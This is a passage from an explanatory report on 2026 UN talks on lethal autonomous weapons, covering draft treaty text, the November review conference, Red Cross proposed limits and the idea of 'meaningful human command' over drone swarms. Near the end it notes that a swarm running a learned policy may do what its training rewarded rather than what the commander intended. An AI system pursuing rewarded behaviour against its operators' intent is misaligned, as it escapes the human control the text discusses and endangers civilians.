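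Human Rights Watch had criticised the deletion of a requirement that the effects of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. According to the Red Cross, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft also restored such requirements, applying them to how the weapons operate. For a swarm, these could be harder to meet than a limit on area, because an operator can confine twelve drones to a rectangle without being able to predict or explain which drone will attack which target.

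On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record how he understood the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The automatic transcript from the United Nations shows two points that matter for swarms:

- The definition turns on what a system is capable of, not on its primary function or the purpose for which someone designed it.
- It distinguishes a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified, from a category within which the system itself determines what to attack. Giving the system such a category does not take it outside the definition.

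"Any rocket launcher in the rectangle" is a category of targets rather than a specific group like "the three launchers parked behind the barn." The valley's swarm would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even though the operator chose the target type. A swarm sent against three known launchers would probably count as one too if its software could replace a missing launcher with one it had just found.

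In the same session, Türkiye stated that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, naming self-protection and navigation as examples. This suggests that a clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day. Türkiye's interpretation would clearly allow a swarm to change its route, and it could also allow a change of target, since navigation and self-protection are only examples.

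The group adopted the report by consensus. Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The chair's summary at that meeting mentioned measures for exercising control and human judgement but did not name the limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. The December wording of 7B therefore indicates what states discussed but does not prove that they agreed to it.

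### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's members then had to decide what to do with the elements. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules.

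The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, the Turkish broadcaster A News reports. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

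The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

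Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. For now, the mandate requires states to keep talking but does not require any operator to limit the area, time, targets or number of attacks.

### What the Red Cross would add

The Red Cross wants two restrictions beyond those in the July draft, one of which is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Under the ban, a swarm could still replan, but its new plan could not target people.

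The other would limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service before the strike. A tank's status does not change in this way, so information about it stays valid for longer.

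The valley's rocket launchers would pass this test, but the propane tanks that a Russian drone probably selected in Zaporizhzhia would not, because a propane tank is not military by nature, even if an army buys the gas. The restriction would also simplify target lists, since an operator could no longer add "lorry" on the grounds that the enemy uses lorries. It would not prevent recognition errors or protect people near a real launcher. The Red Cross therefore also wants to keep the ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects.

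This last rule would be the strictest for a swarm that replans. An operator would have to be able to anticipate the effects of every plan the software might adopt, or tighten the limits to exclude some of those plans.

### Is existing law sufficient?

By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the treaty, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Russia also argued, without giving evidence, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

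The United States has argued that the law of armed conflict does not itself require human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain conceded this in a 2025 session but replied that human control is essential for complying with the law, because people have to make informed judgements and control a weapon's effects. Brazil added that the kind of control needed depends on the weapon, the environment and the mission.

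The American argument is right about the treaty's wording, since the protocol sets out what attackers must verify, weigh and prevent but does not mention control. General rules also have a practical advantage, because they can apply to mines, missiles and swarms, while detailed rules may be outdated by the time states ratify them.

But general rules leave much to each state's interpretation. One government could treat the launch as the attack and let a swarm select new targets for six hours without contact, while another could treat each strike as an attack and require approval for every new target. Both could claim to follow existing law. Austria warned against such a patchwork of national interpretations. According to Varella, Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present challenges, not whether its wording already appears in the law.

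The case for new rules is therefore strongest where existing law supports both interpretations: how long a search may last, how far a swarm may change its targets, and what it must do when nobody can communicate with it. A text that only repeated the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution would leave these questions to each state. Even a binding version of 7B would need more detail to settle them.

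### From human control to human command

For years, campaigners and many researchers have called for "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this idea assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. The paper proposes "meaningful human command" for armed forces whose machines take on more complex work.

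The proposal draws on mission command, a practice dating back to the Prussian army in which a commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues list its four functions as establishing intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. They cite Australian military doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is the narrower authority to direct part of what others do.

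"Meaningful human command" describes the role of a swarm's operator better than piloting with a joystick does. Under such command, the swarm could change its routes, roles and perhaps targets, provided that it served the commander's intent and stayed within the constraints.

The comparison with a human subordinate is less convincing when the plan changes. A lieutenant who turns from one launcher to another makes a new decision and has a personal legal duty to call off the attack if a bus arrives. The lieutenant can also refuse an order or ask what the commander meant. When a swarm's auction redirects a munition to attack another launcher, nobody makes a new decision. The people who approved the limits remain responsible, although they may not know about the second launcher.

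Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues assess whether machines can meet its principles and, for several, answer "yes and no", depending on the context. A machine running a learned control policy does what its training rewarded, which may not be what the commander intended.

Supporters of command can answer that commanders have always been accountable for actions they did not individually approve, and that demanding close control will lead armies to keep only nominal human control. These are good reasons not to require approval for every turn, but they do not establish that a swarm may select new targets as freely as a platoon can.

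Most lieutenants ordered to stop the rockets "without harming the villagers" would leave a launcher alone if children were standing next to it, even if nobody had mentioned children. The swarm needs that condition written as a rule its software can check, such as not diving if it detects a person within 100 metres. It also needs an operator to cancel the attack if the software fails to detect someone.
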